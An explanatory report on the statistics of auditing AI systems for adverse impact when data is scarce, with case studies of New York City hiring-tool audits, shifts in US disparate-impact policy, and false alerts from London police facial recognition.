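# Auditing AI systems for adverse impacts when outcome data is scarce or still accumulating

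## What an audit for adverse impact measures, and how data runs short

An audit for adverse impact checks whether an AI system leaves people worse off, or leaves one group worse off than another. Employers audit software that ranks job applicants, hospitals audit scores that pick patients for extra care, and regulators and researchers audit other organizations' systems. A hiring tool that passes over women has an adverse impact on them whether or not anyone intended it.

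Outcome audits examine what happened to people rather than how the software works, and they can be done with very little information. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recount in *Access Denied*, a study of the data that auditors need, that the institute could not query the system and never saw its input data. It had tables counting the algorithm's correct and incorrect past decisions for each group, and these served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

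### From a worry to a number

An auditor first has to define the harm, the people to study, and the comparison to make. For a tool that screens job applications, the harm might be losing the chance of an interview. The people might be everyone who applied last year or only those who met the minimum requirements, and the choice can change the result. The comparison might be between women and men, or between this year's applicants and those who applied before the company bought the tool. The auditor needs all three definitions to estimate a rate (how often the harm happens) or a gap (how much more often it happens to one group than to another).

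In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) start with choosing the population to study, before any calculation. The right population is usually the people the system will make decisions about, such as the loan applicants in a lender's area. If the auditor cannot sample those people at random, the findings apply only to the kind of people sampled.

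Most audits of hiring and lending systems start from the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects or approves. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In December 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) approved a rule to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

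An auditor can compute selection rates from only two facts about each person, the decision and the group, but these rates do not show whether the decisions were right. To check that, the auditor also needs the outcome, meaning what happened to the person, and can then compute error rates for each group and compare them. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among all those who should not have been flagged, such as the share of honest claimants whom a fraud detector marks as suspect. The false negative rate is the share of real cases that the system missed. Which error causes harm depends on the use, since false positives harm honest claimants in fraud detection and false negatives harm sick patients in medical screening.

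All of this assumes that the records measure what the auditor takes them to measure. Validity is the degree to which they do, and it is less certain whenever the auditor has to use a proxy. A group proxy stands in for unrecorded group membership, as when an auditor infers race from a surname and an address. An outcome proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome of interest, as when an auditor uses the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is. Auditors can test a proxy against better records where some exist, but they often use a proxy because there are none.

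### One impact ratio, worked through

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 6 of 20 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. That is evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

If the tool had picked one more woman, the selection rate for women would have been 7 of 20, or 35%, and the ratio would have been 0.875. That is above 0.8, so it would no longer be evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had picked one fewer woman than it did, the ratio would have been 0.625. Each woman picked changes the ratio by 0.125, so a single hiring decision determines whether it falls above or below 0.8.

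The regulation, published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), makes an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, it lets agencies consider evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. Official guidance that the consultancy DCI quotes in *Minuscule Shortfalls* goes further and advises against enforcement where selecting one different person would change the result.

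A confidence interval turns this unease into a figure. It is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a ratio, the common method works with logarithms, because a ratio can never fall below zero but can rise without limit, and taking the logarithm makes the errors roughly symmetric. Its formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is:

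SE of ln(ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a is the number of women selected out of n₁, and b is the number of men selected out of n₂. With the numbers above:

SE = √(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.363

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to each side of ln(0.75), which is −0.288. Converting back from logarithms:

exp(−0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.363) ≈ 0.37 to 1.53

So the data fits a tool that selects women at little more than a third of the men's rate. It also fits a tool that selects women half again as often as men. (The interval is approximate, and with only six selected women other standard methods would give somewhat different limits.)

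Almost all of that width comes from the term 1/6. The audit has too few women, so records on a million more men, with the same selection rate, would only narrow the interval to about 0.38 to 1.46. With ten times as many men and women, and the same rates, the interval becomes 0.60 to 0.94. That excludes 1, so the auditor can conclude that women fare worse, but it does not exclude 0.8. Even a hundred times the data, 12,000 applicants in all, gives 0.70 to 0.81. Because that interval still just includes 0.8, the auditor cannot tell whether the ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold.

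When an interval contains the pass-fail threshold, the verdict may be sensitive to more than sampling. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports intervals for its impact ratios and gaps, and flags those that contain the threshold. The study then reran the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic with fewer digits. In one comparison, the change in settings flipped 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the threshold and none of the other 43.

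### Seven ways the data runs short

Small groups are only one kind of data shortage. The table lists seven and shows whether more records of the same kind would help with each. In the last row, a "label" is the answer recorded as correct for a case.

| Shortage | Example | Would more of the same records help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded group membership | A tax return has no box for race | No, each new record has the same gap |
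| Groups are small | 20 women among 120 applicants | Yes |
| The harm is rare | Self-driving cars seldom kill anyone | Yes, but it takes a great many |
| The outcome comes late | A borrower defaults three years into a loan | Only after the wait |
| The outcome shows only for some people | Nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid | No |
| The records hold the wrong thing | A hospital has patients' costs, and the auditor wants to know their illness | No |
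| Labels are costly | A person has to read a chatbot conversation to judge whether it did harm | Only with money to label them |

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for the fifth row, where outcomes are recorded only for people who received a certain decision, such as release on bail or a loan.

The last column turns on the difference between sampling error and bias. Sampling error is the luck of the draw, the reason that one batch of applicants gives 0.75 and the next gives 0.9. It shrinks as data accumulates, in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. Bias is error that points the same way however many records come in, and more data leaves it where it was. (The word has a second life in this field, where people also use it for unfair treatment. Here it means systematic error in a measurement.)

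Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure sampling error. They trained a model to predict reoffending among about 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, then audited it with smaller and smaller samples. The model's true gap between racial groups was 7 percentage points, to the disadvantage of Black parolees. More than a tenth of the samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of the samples of 500, instead showed a slight disadvantage for white parolees. Neither sample size is tiny by the standards of the field.

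The same simulations also produced systematic error. The researchers removed features from the audit data before running it through the model. Removing unimportant features had little effect, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditor, because the model was scoring incomplete descriptions of people. Adding more data with the same feature missing would not have corrected the error.

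More data can make a biased audit more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) tests audits of algorithms that make decisions about people in different places. It simulates cities in which the algorithm is fair and compares each with a benchmark, a model of what a fair city should look like. One benchmark left out a harmless kind of geographic clustering. It wrongly flagged 11.0% of the fair cities at a sample size of 400, 16.4% at 800, and 21.4% at 1,600. The correct benchmark's rate stayed near the intended 5% throughout. As the sample grows, noise hides less of the mismatch between the wrong benchmark and the fair cities, and the auditor blames that mismatch on the algorithm.

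A confidence interval like the one above accounts only for sampling error. If faults in the software made many women give up halfway through a video interview, and the hiring records list only those who finished, more records will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### How many people an audit needs

Where sampling error is the problem, an auditor can calculate in advance how much data would be enough. The calculation depends on power, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Auditors mostly use the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size.

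Take selection rates of 40% and 32%, a pair whose impact ratio is exactly 0.8. For two groups of equal size, the formula that Singh and colleagues give comes down to:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.32, the formula gives about 561 people in each group. A common variant, which pools the two rates to calculate the false-alarm part, gives 564. The difference doesn't matter, since the tutorial treats such figures as rough approximations.

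By contrast, an audit of the 100 men and 20 women would detect a difference about one time in ten if the true selection rates were 40% for men and 32% for women. For the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the tool would have to select as few as around 14% of women.

The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Telling 40% from 36% takes about 2,300 people per group. The sample needed also depends on how high the rates are, which the four-fifths rule doesn't reflect. Rates of 5% and 4% have the same impact ratio as 40% and 32%, 0.8, but telling 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 people per group, twelve times as many. A tool that selects a small share of applicants is therefore much harder to audit than one that selects nearly half.

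Error rates need even more data, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. False negatives, for example, can occur only among the real cases. Singh and colleagues work through a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000, comparing white and Black people. Detecting its 9-point gap in the share predicted to be high earners takes 855 people, while detecting the larger 11-point gap in how often it recognises actual high earners takes 1,379. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in how often a "low income" prediction is right takes 846,671.

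Those totals assume that the auditor chooses how many people to draw from each group. In this example, the best split is close to half and half. Black people made up about 7% of the data, so a simple random draw of 855 would include fewer than 60 of them, and the calculation would no longer hold. The tutorial therefore recommends sampling each group separately. The best split draws more people from the group whose results vary more, which is not necessarily the minority.

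Real audits seldom have such freedom, and the number of people in each subgroup drops fast when audits combine characteristics. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, divides patients into 78 subgroup cells. The median cell has 308 patients, 54 cells have fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. Testing all 78 cells at a 5% significance level would also produce about four false alarms even if the model had no disparities.

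*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how group size limits a test for whether a system disadvantages a group. If the system rejects 30% of everyone, a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections before the disparity is statistically significant at the 5% level. The group needs 8 rejections if the overall rate is 40%, and 9 if it is 50%. If the system rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. If each person faces a 90% chance of rejection, 35 people will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9^35), and 2.5% is the share that a two-sided 5% test allots to each direction. In a smaller group, the disparity would not be statistically significant even if every member were rejected. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), calls this range of group sizes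 the "no-power zone".

The 2025 paper also tested the practice of comparing a gap with one fixed threshold regardless of group size, and found that it could raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. On COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on criminal defendants, a threshold of 10 percentage points flagged one small subgroup in roughly half of 20 random splits of the same data. On a census dataset, it missed a gap in a large group even though the sample was easily large enough to establish it.

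Some audit designs now account for these limits from the start. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests of language models, compares a model's responses to matched pairs of prompts. Its power calculation showed that 30 pairs would detect only flagrant one-sidedness in what the model refuses to answer, so the designers raised the number to 50. The test is still insensitive, because detecting a three-to-one imbalance takes about 30 pairs in which the model refuses one prompt and answers the other. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, the software automatically prints "insufficient sample" and an interval, with no test, so whoever writes up the results doesn't decide whether the sample is large enough.

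### When the count of harms is zero

Power calculations need some harms to count. An audit may find no cases of a rare harm, and the observed rate of 0% is then not a useful estimate of the risk. A simple method can still give an upper limit on that risk.

Suppose each trial has a chance p of harm, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

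(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 trials with no harm, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no harm. A single harm among them would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

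Under the same rule, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for smaller groups. If a system has harmed none of 300 men and none of 60 women, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1% for the men and about 5% for the women.

The upper limit is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of actual use. If the model handles all the variants of a scenario alike, a thousand test conversations written by varying 50 scenarios are much closer to 50 trials than to 1,000. If the test conditions differ from those of actual use, the limit applies only to the test conditions, which are probably less demanding.

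### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In the earlier example with 20 women, the interval for the impact ratio, 0.37 to 1.53, includes 1, so a standard test finds no statistically significant difference. That result reflects the size of the audit more than the tool. The audit had about a one in ten chance of detecting a gap right at the four-fifths line, so it would very probably have found no significant difference even if the tool had a gap that large.

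Newer fairness measures can be misread in the same way. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring a disparity by the distance from zero to the nearest end of its confidence interval, which counts only the part that sampling noise cannot explain. This stops developers from adjusting a model in response to noise in small groups. But the score is zero whenever the interval contains zero, so a group of 15 people can score zero either because the system treats them well or because the group is too small to distinguish a disparity from noise.

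An auditor who wants to show that any difference is too small to matter has to test for that directly, with an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a tolerance band for such differences and passes the system only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies this test to prices set by algorithms, with a verdict of "Insufficient Information" for intervals too wide to fit. For the hiring tool, a natural band for the ratio of selection rates would run from 0.8 to its reciprocal, 1.25. The tool's confidence interval extends past both ends. Even if the observed selection rates were 40% for both men and women, the auditor would need roughly 230 people in each group for a 95% interval to fit inside that band.

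Under an ordinary test, the system counts as fair until the evidence shows otherwise, so scarce data favors whoever runs it, whereas under an equivalence test a system with too little data doesn't pass. Singh and colleagues suggest the ordinary form for external audits, where rejecting the assumption of fairness amounts to a finding against the system. They note that internal auditors may prefer to swap the assumptions so that they can conclude the model is fair. The choice of test seldom changes the result when data is plentiful, but it determines the result when the data covers only 20 women. Since the company usually holds the records, using an equivalence test at least gives it a reason to find more data.

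## Hiring tools in New York City: audits with applicants' race and sex missing

Employers seldom publish figures on whom their hiring software selects. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires some to do so. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

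The audit consists mostly of selection rates and impact ratios. If the software gives applicants a score instead of deciding who moves forward, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

The city takes its groups from the EEO-1, a form on which US employers reported the sex and race of their workforce to the EEOC. A full audit has 23 ratios, one for each of the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and category. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

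The law does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with the law, and any claim of discrimination would fall under other laws.

Even with more data, the scoring rate can also fail to show a disparity in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

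### Finding the audits

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analyzed every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue. The city kept no public register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results. The team had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could verify its data.

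They collected 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job. The collection included reports from about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

That gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool. An outsider can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover, a problem Wright and colleagues called "null compliance" in an earlier study. The published audits may also overrepresent tools with good ratios, since an employer with poor ratios has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

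### What the audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. When they treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio that low. None of the low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favored a group of white applicants over a group of non-white applicants by enough to break the rule. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

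The 53% is weaker evidence of discrimination than it might seem, because each audit compares so many groups. Suppose a tool selects people from every group with the same 50% probability, and each of the 14 combinations of race and sex has 100 applicants. The observed selection rates will typically range from about 42% to 58% by chance. In about nine out of ten such audits, at least one ratio will fall below 0.8. Dividing by the highest rate makes low ratios more likely, because the highest of 14 noisy rates is usually above the true rate.

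Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. That is about 30 ratios per report, so the other 4% amount to more than one low ratio per report on average. A confidence interval would help readers judge how much chance matters in a given audit, but the law doesn't require one.

Auditors also applied the definition of the impact ratio differently. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were audits of tools sold by HireVue. The auditor, DCI Consulting Group, had combined its data in a way that sometimes made a less selected group the point of comparison. The researchers left two other tools, including a plagiarism detector, out of this part of the analysis because being "selected" by them was bad for the applicant.

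Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not how many of those people the tool selected.

### How far the missing applicants could move a ratio

Nobody can calculate the true impact ratio from such an audit, but its published numbers limit what the ratio could be. Suppose the audit covers n known members of a group, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x people belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. So:

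s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, the tool selected 20 of the 50 applicants known to be women, a rate of 0.40, and the sex of 30 other applicants is unknown. The true rate for women could be as low as 20/80, or 0.25, or as high as 50/80, or 0.625.

Gerchick and colleagues divide both bounds on the selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, which they leave unchanged, to get bounds on the impact ratio. If the tool selected 60 of 120 known men, a rate of 0.50, the published ratio for women is 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The bounds run from 0.50 to 1.25, so the tool may select women at anywhere from half the rate of men to 1.25 times their rate.

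These bounds account for missing data but not sampling error, so they are not a confidence interval. They would stay the same if the audit had ten times as many applicants with the same share missing. They also don't show which values are more likely.

In audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing race or sex data, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

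In the example, women are 50 of the 170 known applicants, so the milder assumption implies that about 9 of the 30 missing applicants are women. Women's selection rate is then between 20/59 and 29/59, and the impact ratio is between 0.68 and 0.98. The ratio is still a range because the assumption gives the number of missing applicants who are women but doesn't specify how many of them the tool selected.

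### Where the bounds are too wide, and where they are too narrow

The 70% figure is easy to misread, because the method takes one ratio at a time and assigns all the applicants with missing data to one group. Each of those ratios could fall below 0.8, but they couldn't all do so together, because the same 30 people can't all be Black women and also all be Asian men.

The extreme case is also far-fetched for small groups. If an audit has 10 known Pacific Islanders and 1,000 applicants of unknown race, the lower bound is calculated as if all 1,000 were Pacific Islanders, for a total of 1,010. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group, and they present the bounds to show how much the missing data could matter.

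In other cases the bounds are too narrow, because the method changes one group's rate and holds the others fixed. Suppose the tool had selected 10 of 20 known men, instead of 60 of 120. The method would still put the lower bound at 0.50. But if 15 of the missing applicants were rejected women and the other 15 were selected men, the rates would be 20/65 for women and 25/35 for men, and the ratio would be about 0.43. This can happen when the group with the highest selection rate is small, which is probably common in these audits because small groups tend to have the most extreme rates.

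The researchers rejected the milder assumption because their reading of the literature suggested that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to have the same mix of groups as people who give it. But even if the mix were the same, the published ratio could still be wrong. The missing data doesn't bias the ratio if, within each group, the tool selected people who answered the question at the same rate as people who didn't. This is true even if women skip the question twice as often as men. But the rates could plausibly differ. For example, applicants who rush through a form may both skip the question and get lower scores.

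The employer could narrow the bounds with data it already has, by counting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 12 of the 30. The lowest possible selection rate for women is then 20/68, or 0.29, which assumes that all 18 of the rejected unknown applicants are women and none of the 12 selected are. The highest is 32/62, or 0.52, which assumes the reverse.

The auditor can now also let the men's rate vary. In the worst case for women, all 18 rejected applicants are women and all 12 selected ones are men, and the impact ratio is 0.54. In the best case, it is 1.19. This range is a little narrower than the original range of 0.50 to 1.25, which held the men's rate fixed.

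Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to publish selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Auditors could also infer applicants' missing race from their names and addresses, as researchers have done in studies of US tax audits, but this adds errors.

### Pooled data and made-up data

The law gives auditors two ways to deal with small samples. They can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If there still isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, they can use test data, which the rules define as any data that doesn't come from an employer's actual use of the tool. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used.

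Pooling reduces sampling error, since several employers together may have the hundreds of applicants per group that few have alone. But the pooled ratio describes the average user of the tool, and an individual employer may be far from the average:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
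| Both together | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

Employer A could post the pooled ratio of 0.95 on its website even though it selects women at half the rate of men. Such differences are realistic because employers use different cut-off scores with the same tool.

Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose one employer selects 10% of its female applicants and 10% of its male applicants, and another selects 50% of each. If 800 women and 200 men apply to the first, and 200 women and 800 men apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 18% for women and 42% for men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

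Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found results that seemed to come from the same underlying analysis in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. An audit could show the difference by reporting the pooled ratio next to the employer's own, with a confidence interval for each. The employer's own interval would often be very wide, so readers would see how uncertain its ratio is.

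With test data, an auditor can examine a tool before anyone has applied for a job through it, and can include as many members of a small group as the calculation needs. But the audit measures the tool's impact only if the tool itself scores the test applications. Some auditors instead made up the scores with a Python function that returns random numbers. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so with enough fake applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

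An auditor who runs the tool on realistic applications learns something about the tool. How well the result applies to a particular employer depends on how closely the test applications resemble the ones the employer receives and whether the employer uses the same cut-off.

### What employers and auditors can say for themselves

The audit firms share some of the critics' concerns. Auditors told Groves and colleagues, whose interviews Gerchick and colleagues summarize, that they had trouble getting the data they felt they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could pick favorable data. Audit firms are among those who have proposed changes to the requirements.

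Employers have a reasonable defense too. The law allows them to pool data and leave out very small groups, and most of the shortcomings the researchers describe occur in audits that follow the rules. Many applicants prefer not to state their race, and pressing them to do so would create a different problem. A low ratio for a group of 15 people may be due to chance, and a bound that assumes the worst about every missing applicant is not evidence that the tool harmed anyone.

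That defense works for employers that simply publish the numbers, but less well for companies that made broader claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group or indicate whether any data was missing. Another tool's dashboard, which used only test data, marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

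A company that makes such claims faces little legal risk under Local Law 144 itself. The researchers knew of no enforcement action by the city when they published. The state comptroller has since reviewed the city's enforcement.

### The four-fifths rule loses its federal backing

Researchers and auditors take the 0.8 threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures; Local Law 144 doesn't contain it. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978 as guidance on applying Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work.

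The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote this kind of claim, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
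3. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio is evidence only for the first step. A pooled ratio is weak evidence even for that step, because it may not closely reflect the practice of the employer in court.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could either keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or throw them out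 and deny people promotions because of the racial makeup of the results.

Under the opinion's interpretation, disparate impact counts only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The worker has to prove that the practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. Under that standard, a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 would probably be lawful if the employer could give a plausible reason for using it.

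A group of former federal officials, including two former EEOC chairs, published a rebuttal on July 1, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII's text has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, as well as intentional discrimination. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. They also call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers.

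The two sides disagree about what a statistical gap means when nobody has shown intent to discriminate. The Justice Department's worry about pressure on employers is most justified where ratios are noisy, because an employer that reacts to every ratio below 0.8 will sometimes be reacting to chance. That problem calls for larger samples and confidence intervals, but it doesn't justify accepting a merely plausible business reason for a large, well-measured gap, particularly when the employer may not understand how the software works.

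The federal agencies have since acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the Guidelines themselves, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

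On the same day, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting workforce data from employers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees had filed the EEO-1 form every year, and the agency had used the forms to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. When the change was proposed in July, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she said the data would still matter for disparate-impact analyses and employers' self-assessments.

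Neither vote changes Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts. State and local agencies can also enforce their own laws, some of which go further than Title VII, according to Husch Blackwell. Employment Law Worldview reports that under the July proposal, the EEOC could still demand workforce data when it investigates a charge.

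Illinois, California, Minnesota, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City have some form of workforce data requirement of their own, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60 year old workforce demographic reporting requirements*. Illinois requires companies with 100 or more employees to file an EEO-1.

Local Law 144 is a city law and remains in force. The city's auditors never relied on the EEO-1 for data, because it counted employees rather than applicants. But the city's rules define the groups in an audit as those that employers must report to the EEOC on that form. Once employers no longer have to file it, the definition refers to a requirement that doesn't exist, and the city may have to list the groups itself.

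## Police facial recognition in London and Essex: judging bias from a handful of errors

British police forces that scan faces in the street know the ethnicity of the few people their cameras wrongly flag but not of the millions who walk past, so they can't work out an error rate for each ethnic group. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology.

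A typical deployment uses a marked van with cameras pointed at a busy street. Beforehand, the police make a watchlist of people they want to find, such as suspects, people under court orders and missing children. The software compares each passing face with every picture on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score reaches the match threshold, the system raises an alert. An operator then compares the two pictures by eye, and officers may approach the person to check who they are, as Essex Police explain on their website.

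The system can fail in two ways. It can flag someone who isn't on the watchlist (a false alert), or fail to flag someone on the watchlist who walks past (a missed match). A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts and more missed matches.

A false alert can be a minor nuisance or a frightening experience. In February 2024 London's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, who works against knife crime. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner.

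### Ten false alerts in London

In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, and the force classed 10 as false. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for less than five minutes each, didn't stop the other four and arrested none of them, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*.

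About 1 in 315,000 faces that passed the camera triggered a false alert, and about 1 in 208 alerts was false. Both figures are averages, so they don't show whether the risk is the same for everyone.

The force said the ethnic imbalance came from "a very small sample size" and was not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the technology, called it "disturbing that 80% of the innocent people wrongly flagged" were Black.

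The following calculation comes from neither side. Suppose false alerts strike passers-by at random, and a share p of the faces scanned belong to Black people. The number of Black people among ten false alerts then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin. The chance of eight or more is:

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

Statisticians call this an exact test because it adds up the probabilities directly. Many standard tests instead approximate them with a bell curve, which is unreliable for counts this small.

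| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more in 10 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001 |
| 36% | 0.006 |
| 40% | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.055 |
| 60% | 0.17 |

If 36% of the faces belonged to Black people, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 170 years of similar data. If half did, it would happen about once in 18 years, and the result would just miss the conventional 5% significance level. The result stops being significant when the share rises above about 49%, or 44% under a two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction.

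So the police claim depends on a figure that nobody recorded. The best available clue to it is where the vans went. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place in* (2025) gives the Black share of residents in three areas the force scanned in 2024: 40.1% in Thornton Heath, 36% in Northumberland Park and 34% around Deptford High Street. These were examples of areas above the London average, and almost half of that year's deployments were in areas that weren't. A share of 36% for the whole city therefore looks generous to the police, and 50% looks unlikely.

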